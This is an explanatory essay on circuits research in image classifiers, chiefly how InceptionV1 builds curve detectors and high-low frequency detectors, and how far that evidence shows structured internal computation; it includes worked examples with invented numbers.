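# Circuits in vision networks as evidence of internal computation, and how far the evidence generalises

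## What is a circuit in a neural network, and what would count as non-trivial computation?

In the study of artificial neural networks, a circuit is a set of units inside a network and the weighted connections between them. Researchers trace circuits to learn how a trained network produces its outputs. The best-studied circuits are in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a 2014 network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In 2020, a group based mainly at OpenAI began publishing a neuron-by-neuron study of this network as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. Distill presented the series as early-stage exploratory research.

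An automatic training procedure adjusted the weights of InceptionV1 to make its labels more accurate. The procedure contains no instruction to detect edges, curves or heads, so finding a readable algorithm in the weights would be evidence that training can produce structured computation without an engineer designing it. Alternatively, the network may hold only a very large number of correlations between pixels and labels, and people may be reading algorithms into them.

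### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. A classifier turns the grid into one score per category and answers with the category that scores highest. The simplest kind multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products. In a set of Stanford course slides, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, work through an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and a constant called the bias adds 1.1:

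0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so this classifier prefers dog to cat.

A convolutional network does the same arithmetic in small pieces, many times over. Each neuron applies its weights to a small patch of its input and repeats the sum at every position with the same weights, so that a detector for vertical edges works in the corner of a picture as well as in the middle. This sliding sum is the convolution. A further step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative result with zero. If aᵢ(p) stands for the activation of neuron i at position p, then a neuron j in the next layer computes

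aⱼ(p) = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢⱼ(d) · aᵢ(p + d))

where d runs over the offsets within the patch, wᵢⱼ(d) is the weight from neuron i at that offset, and bⱼ is the bias. A positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative one inhibits it. With a patch of 5 × 5 positions, 25 weights link each pair of neurons, and one can draw them as a small picture.

The first layer works on pixels, the second on the outputs of the first, and so on up to a final layer that gives the class scores. Without the ReLU, any stack of such layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program calculates how the error on labelled images would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each detector once, however many image positions it covers.

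### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A neuron fires when its activation rises well above zero, and its feature is the property of the input that makes it fire, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or a wheel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in the Distill series, defines a feature more formally as a scalar function of the input. It reserves "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. A feature can also be spread across several neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space, which is a weighted combination of the neurons.

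Dataset examples are the most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to. They are real images from a collection such as ImageNet, ranked by how strongly they make the neuron fire. They show the variety of things that excite the neuron, but they do not separate the features that cause it to fire from those that happen to appear alongside them. A neuron that fires for photographs of dogs might be responding to the head, the snout, the fur or the lawn behind the dog.

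Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Patterns appear in the final image because they raised the activation, so the method points to what causes the neuron to activate. Without constraints, it mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but never occurs in photographs. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, or slightly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step to favour patterns that activate the neuron despite these changes.

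Visualisations can still mislead. A plain visualisation of one neuron in InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several visualisations that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly fur texture. One of the dataset examples was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a 2020 talk, Olah asks whether another neuron detects dog heads, snouts, or some fur texture that occurs only on heads. In this case the visualisation shows snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement, which favours the head.

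Ablation tests whether a neuron matters to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) hold a neuron's activation at a fixed value (zero in their experiments) and measure how far performance falls.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. For example, a car detector midway through InceptionV1 receives excitation from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. These weights mean little on their own, but a researcher who knows what the neurons at both ends respond to can read them as a description of a car.

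*Zoom In* makes three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three propositions about cells that Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839, of which two lasted and one proved badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal, and thought circuits research could survive if universality proved false. They also reported polysemantic neurons, which fit the first claim poorly because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues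 suspected that the cause was superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over several neurons that also serve other features.

### The dispute over meaningful features

Most researchers accepted that the first layer of a vision network detects edges, but they disagreed about what later layers do. On the traditional account, later layers combine edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, in which textures matter more than an object's overall shape. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had already argued that such networks tend to learn surface statistics of the training images rather than abstract concepts.

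Other sceptics doubted that readable neurons are important. Morcos and colleagues scored each neuron's class selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its mean activation for all other classes. The score runs from 0 for a neuron that fires equally for every class to 1 for a neuron that fires for only one. In networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ablating highly selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. On CIFAR-10, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.43).

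*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that some neurons matter more than random directions for accuracy on particular classes, although their advantage for overall accuracy was small. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) pointed to redundancy, since selectivity looked mildly beneficial after all when experimenters ablated many neurons together. It also warned that easily interpreted neurons encourage too much reliance on intuition.

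That warning applies directly to circuits, but the selectivity result is less relevant than it may seem, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A curve detector that fires for plates, snakes and wheels alike would get a low class selectivity score however well it detected curves. The disagreement was also partly about terminology. Olah and colleagues complained that people had no clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

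The answer affects whether people can check AI systems by examining their internals. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If a network's internal variables have meanings people can understand, an inspector can trace how the network reaches an answer and predict failures on untested inputs. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the Distill series, argues that a network made entirely of meaningful neurons and circuits could be completely reverse engineered.

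### Four hypotheses about what a network does

A network might label images correctly in very different ways. Four hypotheses, from least to most structured, are stored lookup, template matching, a tally of local cues, and a structured algorithm with intermediate variables.

In its plainest form, stored lookup is the nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that keeps every training image and gives a new picture the label of the most similar one. Everything then depends on the measure of similarity, and comparing pixels is a poor one. Li and colleagues show a photograph next to three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that deep networks are lookup with a better measure. A kernel machine computes

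y = g(Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b)

where x is the new image, the xᵢ are the training images, K measures similarity, the aᵢ are the weights of the examples, b is a constant and g is an optional final function. Domingos proved that gradient descent with vanishingly small steps leads to a model of roughly this form, whatever the architecture. Two images count as similar if, over the course of training, the same small changes to the weights would have moved the outputs for both in the same way. He concluded that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations.

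The theorem cannot settle the matter, though, because it applies to every network trained by gradient descent, whether or not the network contains curve detectors. The measure of similarity depends on the network itself, including its intermediate features. Domingos also notes that the aᵢ and b depend on the new image, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Experiments provide stronger evidence against plain memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels.

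Template matching replaces the stored examples with one pattern per class. In the four-pixel classifier, the weights for "cat" form a template the size of the image, and the score measures how well the picture fits it. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of Stanford's teaching notes, describes a learned horse template that seems to have two heads, because the training images show horses facing both left and right and a single template has to merge them. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) showed that a large class of deep networks also compares each image with class templates through a weighted sum, but in these networks the templates change with the image. Template matching is therefore a correct description of these networks, but it doesn't explain how they arrive at a suitable template, which is where any interesting computation would take place.

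A network that tallies local cues adds up evidence from small patches and ignores where they lie. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets that are limited to this strategy. A BagNet scores each patch, at most 33 pixels across, for every class and averages the scores over the image. They remark that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle. BagNets still label ImageNet pictures well, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network is computing anything more elaborate.

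The most demanding hypothesis is that the network runs a structured algorithm with intermediate variables. Olah likens an unexplained network to a program whose variables (is_line, is_curve, is_wheel, is_car) all have unknown definitions. In such an algorithm, each variable represents a property of the image, is computed from earlier variables by a rule that depends on their arrangement, and can be used to compute later ones. The algorithm can detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combine the two cases, whereas a single template would blur them. "Non-trivial computation" means an algorithm of this kind. A network may use one for some purposes and still rely on local cues for others.

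### Four tests for a structured algorithm

Composition is the easiest test to apply. Researchers check whether the weights build a feature from simpler ones in a suitable arrangement. In the car detector, wheels excite the neuron at the bottom of its patch and windows excite it at the top, whereas a pure tally would give a wheel the same weight everywhere. Passing this test is not conclusive, because BagNets also compute their patch scores through many stacked layers, so a network can compose features within a small patch and still only tally over the whole image.

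A second test is whether several later features reuse an intermediate variable in the way its supposed meaning predicts. Curve detectors, for instance, should help to build detectors for circles and spirals, whereas a class template contributes only to the score of its own class. Reuse also helps to expose a wrong label, because a neuron that actually responded to a texture common on curved objects would be of little use for detecting where a circle closes.

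Editing the weights is a stricter test of an interpretation. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit. Unlike ordinary ablation, which measures how far performance falls, this test checks whether it falls on the inputs the interpretation predicts. Olah reports that after one such edit, which removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A strict version of the test would require the experimenter to write down the prediction beforehand and also check that left-facing animals kept their labels.

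The hardest test is reimplementation, in which someone sets the weights of a new network by hand, using only the description. A description that omits something essential will produce a network that fails. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared such handmade neurons with the trained ones on artificial curves and found that their responses approximately matched across a range of radii and orientations. A match of this kind proves that the described algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour. But two different mechanisms can respond alike to the same curves, so to show that the trained network uses that algorithm, the researcher also has to find the same steps in the trained weights.

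## How does InceptionV1 detect curves?

InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curved lines and curved boundaries, each at a different angle. They are in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short). The OpenAI group chose them as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which hardly anyone disputes, and object detectors, which sceptics doubt. Researchers can also easily make thousands of artificial curves to test the neurons, which are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. In 2020 the group described finding curves across natural photographs as arguably an unsolved problem in conventional computer vision.

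### What the ten neurons respond to

A curve's orientation is the direction in which it bulges. The top of a circle bulges upwards and the bottom bulges downwards, so orientations span 360 degrees, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn. Each of the ten neurons responds most strongly to one orientation. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its activation fell gradually and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. A plot of activation against angle is called a tuning curve, a standard tool in visual neuroscience. Each curve neuron's tuning curve has a single, roughly bell-shaped hump, and together the ten humps cover most of the 360 degrees.

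The ten neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two wide gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. Double-curve neurons in 3b, which respond at two very different orientations, partly explain the unevenness. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found further curve detectors in the gaps by analysing combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

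The neurons respond to curves of a wide range of sizes around a typical radius of about 60 pixels. They also respond a little to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, which makes sense if a straight edge is seen as a curve with an infinite radius. Their response changes little with colour, brightness or texture, or when the curved shape is filled in. Olah and colleagues use the name "curve detector" only for neurons that respond to a simple arc, and exclude neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes because those use curves as parts.

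### One neuron on photographs

The researchers studied neuron 3b:379 more closely than the other nine because some of the tests required a lot of manual work. Before the ReLU, its average value on ImageNet is about −200, so it is normally far from firing. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the frequency of its positive activations falls exponentially with their strength.

Images sampled at random from each level of the neuron's activation change gradually from one level to the next. The images that activate it most contain curves that resemble its feature visualisation. Images with weakly positive activations contain curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Images with activations around zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some contain curves about 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation. The most negative activations come from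 curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. A neuron that responded only to the amount of curved edge would not activate less for those curves than for images with no curves.

Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks, so it could conceivably be a clock detector. The researchers checked this with attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs. Since the value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, each neuron in the previous layer contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. Feature visualisation can turn these contributions into a picture of what activated the neuron in a particular photograph. These pictures showed that the curves in the photographs activated it.

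Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. He drew a fixed number from each band of activation and used four labels:

- A curve has roughly the neuron's orientation and crosses most of the image.
- An imperfect curve is similar but has a clear defect, such as being too flat or having a corner in it.
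- An opposing curve is more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.
- An unrelated image has no curve.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, although many images outside the first two groups still made the neuron fire.

Strong activations are so rare that they barely show in a simple count of images. By Cammarata's labels, the neuron fires weakly or not at all on most of the curves in ImageNet. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. They therefore also weighted each activation by its size. A level of activation *a* that occurs with probability p(*a*) contributes *a* × p(*a*) to the neuron's expected activation. In an invented example, an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images contributes 0.5, as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 20. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account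 for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata labelled as something else. The researchers suspected labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Attribution often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and after looking at hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages, which made subtle cases hard to judge. But attribution alone can't show that the labels were wrong, because its pictures are built from the neuron's own inputs. Many of those are line and curve detectors, so the pictures will tend to show curves whether or not a person would find one in the photograph. Fresh labels from several people would be better evidence, because all of these labels came from one person and concern one neuron.

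### One neuron on drawings

Photographs are not labelled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied both systematically. Neuroscientists use the same method on living neurons. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) had already taken an electrophysiologist's approach to a deep network and found many units selective for boundary curvature.

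Simple drawings of curves raised the activation of neuron 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that activated it most had roughly the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualisation. When the responses are plotted by curvature and orientation, the strong ones fill a triangle, because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. This happens because a tighter arc itself contains more orientations, from a narrow range in a nearly straight arc to all of them in a circle.

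A neuron that responded to any shape at roughly the right angle might do well on these drawings too. To test this, the researchers drew corners with two straight sides. The neuron responded when one side ran along a tangent of the curve it detects (a straight line that touches the curve at a point and runs in the same direction there). It responded more strongly when both sides were tangent to the curve, which is when a corner most resembles a curve. The strongest response also rose at each stage as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner, so the neuron responds to corners only to the extent that they resemble curves.

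The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in radius or orientation sometimes moved the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors fragile and reported the same problem as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only these two properties, and they expected that changing pixels freely would reveal worse cases. The strongest responses still came from the right curves, so this fragility does not suggest that 3b:379 detects something else. But knowing that it is a curve detector only lets us predict which images will usually excite it, and its response to a particular image may differ.

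### How the network assembles a curve

The connections explain much of this behaviour. Roughly, Gabor filters combine into proto-lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the full curve detectors in layer 3b. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape the later neuron detects.

The first layer, conv2d0, works directly on pixels. Many of its neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or stripe at one angle and one exact position. They nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so if one responds to an edge that is dark on the left and light on the right, its partner responds to the reverse.

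In the second layer, conv2d1, a neuron can add up several Gabor filters at similar angles, including both members of a pair. The resulting complex Gabor responds to an edge at its angle regardless of which side is darker, and it tolerates small shifts in position. This step probably accounts for some of the later curve detectors' insensitivity to brightness. Each neuron in this layer has only one weight for each neuron in the previous layer, not a grid of weights for different positions, so it cannot join edges end to end.

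That becomes possible in the third layer, conv2d2, where each neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 positions. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer respond to a single longer line. Others combine short edges to detect very small curves. One group responds to several nested arcs at once, and the researchers believe this group helps later detectors respond to curves of different radii.

Colour detectors also contribute to line detection. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a line detector that is excited when the colour changes from one side of the line to the other, and inhibited when the colour changes along the line. The particular colours don't matter, so a red shape on green and a blue shape on yellow can both activate it. Any curve detector that takes its input from such line detectors will also respond regardless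 of the particular colours.

The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors. They resemble the ones in mixed3b but also respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, a fault the researchers call an echo. The curve detectors in conv2d2 have the same fault. One likely reason is that an arch and a bowl are both horizontal at their midpoints, so a detector that relies on short edges near the middle will respond a little to both.

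The full curve detectors in 3b have no echoes. Each one combines lines and early curves over a patch of 5 × 5 positions. When an early detector and a full detector have the same orientation, the 25 weights between them are positive along the curve's path and zero or slightly negative around it. An early detector that fires anywhere on the path therefore increases the full detector's activation. Early detectors at the opposite orientation have negative weights along the path, which fits the lack of echoes in 3b.

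The weights have finer structure when the detectors' orientations differ slightly. A curve's direction changes along its length, so the right-hand end of an arch resembles an arch turned slightly clockwise. As expected, an early detector with a slightly different orientation often has its largest positive weights at the end of the curve it matches better. This arrangement would be unnecessary if the network merely collected curved fragments.

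The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve detector, an example of equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues show this with four detectors at 90-degree intervals, which they chose for their clean weights and even spacing, so detectors with messier weights may follow the pattern less closely. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that line detectors also combine into curve detectors in a vision transformer, a network with a very different design from InceptionV1.

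Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when a curve has short lines at right angles to it, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing, and there is still no agreed explanation for it. It might reflect real objects, such as spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, or it might help the network detect fur. It might also be a side effect of how the circuit tells a single line from a repeating texture, since a set of parallel stripes contains many lines but no single outline. When the researchers used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted perpendicular lines to the tracings.

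### A small convolution with invented numbers

A simplified example shows how these weights distinguish one shape from another. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a full curve detector responds to arches, which bulge upwards, and that it has only two inputs. One is an early detector for small arches and the other is an early detector for small bowls, which bulge downwards. The patch has 3 × 3 positions instead of 5 × 5, the bias is −2, and the weights are as follows:

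```
From the arch detector      From the bowl detector
   -1   +3   -1                 0   -3    0
   +3   -1   +3                -3    0   -3
    0    0    0                 0    0    0
```

The three weights of +3 trace an arch through the left, top and right of the patch. The weights of −3 from the bowl detector lie along the same path.

If the image contains a matching arch, the arch detector fires with a strength of 1 at those three positions and the bowl detector does not fire. If the image contains an opposing bowl, the bowl detector fires with a strength of 1 at the left, bottom and right, and the arch detector does not fire. A straight horizontal line through the middle row makes both early detectors fire with a strength of 0.4 at each of its three positions.

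| Image | From the arch detector | From the bowl detector | Total with bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Opposing bowl | 0 | −3 + 0 − 3 = −6 | −8 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.4 × (3 − 1 + 3) = 2 | 0.4 × (−3 + 0 − 3) = −2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

The totals follow the same order as the activations of 3b:379, with matching curves highest, straight lines in the middle and opposing curves lowest. An arch with its left end missing would score 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, so an imperfect curve produces a weaker response. Without the inhibition from the bowl detector, the straight line would score 2 − 2 = 0, and a slightly stronger line would make the neuron fire.

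The neuron's response also depends on where the arches are. If three small arches are stacked in the middle column, their total is 3 − 1 + 0 − 2 = 0, and the neuron does not fire. A tally of local cues would give three small arches the same score wherever they were, so this detector passes the test of composition at the scale of its own patch.

### What the weights leave out

The real weights are harder to read than this. In 3b, the signal from the previous layer first passes through a bottleneck, a small set of intermediate neurons that reduces computation. The published pictures show the product of the weights on both sides of the bottleneck, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

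This shortcut is sometimes misleading, as *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) shows with neurons that detect object boundaries. Fine texture can excite such a neuron through one route and inhibit it through another, depending on the image. Multiplying out the weights cancels the two effects, so texture appears to have no influence. Nothing suggests that this happens with the main curve weights, and the responses to photographs and drawings agree with them. But a missing connection in one of these pictures is weaker evidence than a strong connection.

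The number of connections is another difficulty, so researchers usually examine the largest weights and leave out a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the explanation depends on the small weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies the choice of connections in a hand-drawn circuit. To measure this, they score each grid of weights by its influence on a chosen neuron, delete the lowest-scoring grids, and compare the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs.

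For one neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, 13 of the 12,864 grids leading to it were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. Other neurons deteriorated quickly as grids were removed, so the result may not hold for the curve detectors. Applying the same measurement to them would show how much of their behaviour the tangent weights explain.

### Seven arguments for calling them curve detectors

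The researchers divide the claim that a neuron detects curves into four parts: causality (curves themselves make the neuron fire), generality (it responds to many kinds of curve), purity (it has no important second function) and family (the neurons jointly cover all orientations). Olah and colleagues' seven arguments support these parts to different degrees.

1. **Feature visualisation.** An image optimised to excite one of these neurons turns out to be a curve, even when the procedure rewards variety, so curves are a cause of the firing and do not merely accompany it. The method covers only the most extreme responses, however, and could miss something that excites the neuron weakly.
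2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain poorer ones. This would reveal a common second trigger. It cannot separate curves from the objects that usually have them, such as clocks.
3. **Synthetic examples.** A drawn curve has no clock around it, so drawings remove that confusion. They also show that straight lines and sharp corners do not produce strong responses. But nobody can draw every possible shape, and a neuron might behave differently on a cluttered photograph.
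4. **Joint tuning.** As an image rotates, one neuron falls silent and the next begins to fire. This makes it very unlikely that the ten neurons are unrelated detectors that all happen to respond to curves. It does not identify what they have in common, because ten rotated detectors for some other asymmetrical pattern would pass the same test.
5. **Feature implementation.** The large weights spell out a way to detect curves and give no sign of a second cause of firing. This explains why the neurons respond as they do. A second cause that depended on many small weights could still escape notice.
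6. **Feature use.** Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, in the arrangement that one would expect. This counts against a mere texture detector. The argument depends on a correct reading of the later neurons, and it does not measure how much the curves affect the network's final answer.
7. **Handwritten circuits.** The handmade network shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient for the responses to drawn curves. Evidence that the trained network uses the same algorithm has to come from the fifth argument.

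The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses fairly well. For example, dataset examples cannot rule out that a neuron responds to clocks rather than curves, but drawings can. Photographs test the neuron amid clutter, which drawings lack. The arguments are not fully independent, though. Researchers usually use feature visualisations to identify the neurons that a weight connects, so a misleading visualisation could distort the fifth and sixth arguments as well as the first.

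Causality and family have the best support, and purity has the least. Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might have a secondary trigger, but conclude that it must be uncommon or cause weaker activations. That is sensible, but strong responses to curves are also uncommon, so a trigger that appeared in one photograph in a thousand could still make up a noticeable part of what the neuron does. The place to look for one is the 45% of expected activation that fell outside Cammarata's two curve labels.

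The sixth argument is also less clear-cut one layer later. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, looks at first like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers prefer to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They treat the interpretation as partly a matter of judgement. The ten neurons in 3b are easier to describe because they come just before the network starts combining abstract shapes into particular objects.

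### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The handmade network in *Curve Circuits* has about 50,000 parameters, which Olah set without consulting the weights of InceptionV1.

Equivariance makes it feasible to choose 50,000 parameters by hand and explain the choices. Once a researcher has worked out how to build a curve detector for one orientation, rotating its weights gives the detectors for the others. The same is true of the lines and early curves that feed them. This reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters. The reduction is also evidence that the trained network's ten curve detectors work in similar ways, because a description this compact would not have come close to reproducing them if each had used a different method.

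The handmade neurons resembled the trained ones on drawn curves but were less robust to changes in colour and texture. This is probably because the trained circuit also uses colour and texture detectors across its layers, while the handmade version concentrates on shape. The description therefore explains how InceptionV1 recognises the geometry of a curve, but is less complete on how it recognises the same curve in fur, metal or shadow.

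A stricter test is to put the handmade neurons inside InceptionV1, where they must process photographs and produce signals that later layers can use. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the OpenAI group did this and mostly recovered the network's original performance. His account is second-hand and gives no number, and he warns that image models are outside his area of expertise. If he is right, the handmade circuit provides most of what the rest of the network uses from the original, despite its weakness with colour and texture.

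Nanda also asks how much performance a better version could recover, for instance one that includes colour. Another of his proposed projects is to apply causal scrubbing to the curve circuit. In causal scrubbing, an experimenter replaces activations inside a network with activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the proposed explanation is correct. For a curve detector, this could mean replacing the activation of an early curve neuron with its activation on a different photograph that has the same curve in the same place. If the curve detector's response changed, something besides the curve must have mattered. Nanda expects the test to be difficult with images, because it is hard to find or make two photographs that agree on exactly one property.

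## What other algorithms have been read from vision-network weights, and are their parts reused?

People expected to find curve detectors, since it is easy to guess how a network might assemble a curve from edges and why a curve would be useful. If researchers could decode only circuits like this, they might be recognising their own ideas in the weights and missing everything unfamiliar. Two other circuits in InceptionV1 are harder cases. One detects a property nobody had predicted, and the other detects dog heads, which are much closer to the network's output labels.

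### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency is the rate at which light and dark alternate across an image. It is high in feathers and woven cloth and low in an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the network's fourth layer, that respond to a high-frequency pattern on one side of their patch of the image and a low-frequency pattern on the other.

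The photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, 3a:136, often show a sharp, textured object, such as the mesh of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. But the neuron also fires for watermark text and for the border between a music player's brushed metal case and its shiny screen. It therefore responds to the change in frequency, which often but not always marks the edge of an object.

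Schubert and colleagues also made artificial images with textures of different frequencies on either side of a border, and varied the border's angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons cover all 360 degrees. Rotating an image by 180 degrees changes a neuron's response, as it does with curves, because the two sides swap places.

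The weights suggest that the detectors get their orientation from the positions at which their inputs excite or inhibit them, rather than from inputs that already have an orientation, as a line detector does. Most of the strong connections from the previous layer to neuron 3a:110 come from two groups of neurons. One group excites it on the left of the patch and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups connect to the other detectors, with the arrangement turned to a different angle.

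To check this grouping, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few simple patterns. With two patterns, the weight from input neuron i to detector j at offset d becomes

wᵢⱼ(d) ≈ hᵢ · Hⱼ(d) + lᵢ · Lⱼ(d)

The non-negative numbers hᵢ and lᵢ give neuron i's share in each of the two patterns, or factors. The grids Hⱼ and Lⱼ, whose entries can be positive or negative, show where detector j places each factor. Every detector shares the same hᵢ and lᵢ, so a researcher has to understand only two grids per detector instead of one for every input neuron.

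Finding two factors proves little, because the method always returns two when asked for two. Testing each factor separately gave better evidence. Feature visualisation produced a generic fine texture for one factor and a generic coarse texture for the other. The researchers then presented textures of a single frequency at many angles. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the angle made little difference to either.

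The high-frequency factor excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the low-frequency factor does the reverse. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a detector has two positions, left and right, and no bias. Its weights for the high-frequency factor are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights for the low-frequency factor are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Each factor has an activation of 1 wherever its texture is present.

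| Image | From the high-frequency factor | From the low-frequency factor | Total | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector distinguishes the top two images, which a tally of local cues could not do because both contain the same textures in the same amounts.

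The real weights are less tidy. Schubert and colleagues note that signals reach these neurons through a bottleneck whose structure resembles their factorisation. This could make the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would, though they found similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. One input neuron, conv2d2:181, already responds to a contrast between textures, but its weights match those of an ordinary member of the high-frequency factor. If a detector used that contrast directly, one might expect a stripe of positive weights along the border.

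### How later neurons use the frequency detectors

The next layer, mixed3b, contains neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. Unlike edge detectors, they combine several kinds of evidence for a boundary, including edges and changes in colour and frequency. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Of the top 20, eight help to detect boundaries. Others respond to bumps, lines, curves or textures.

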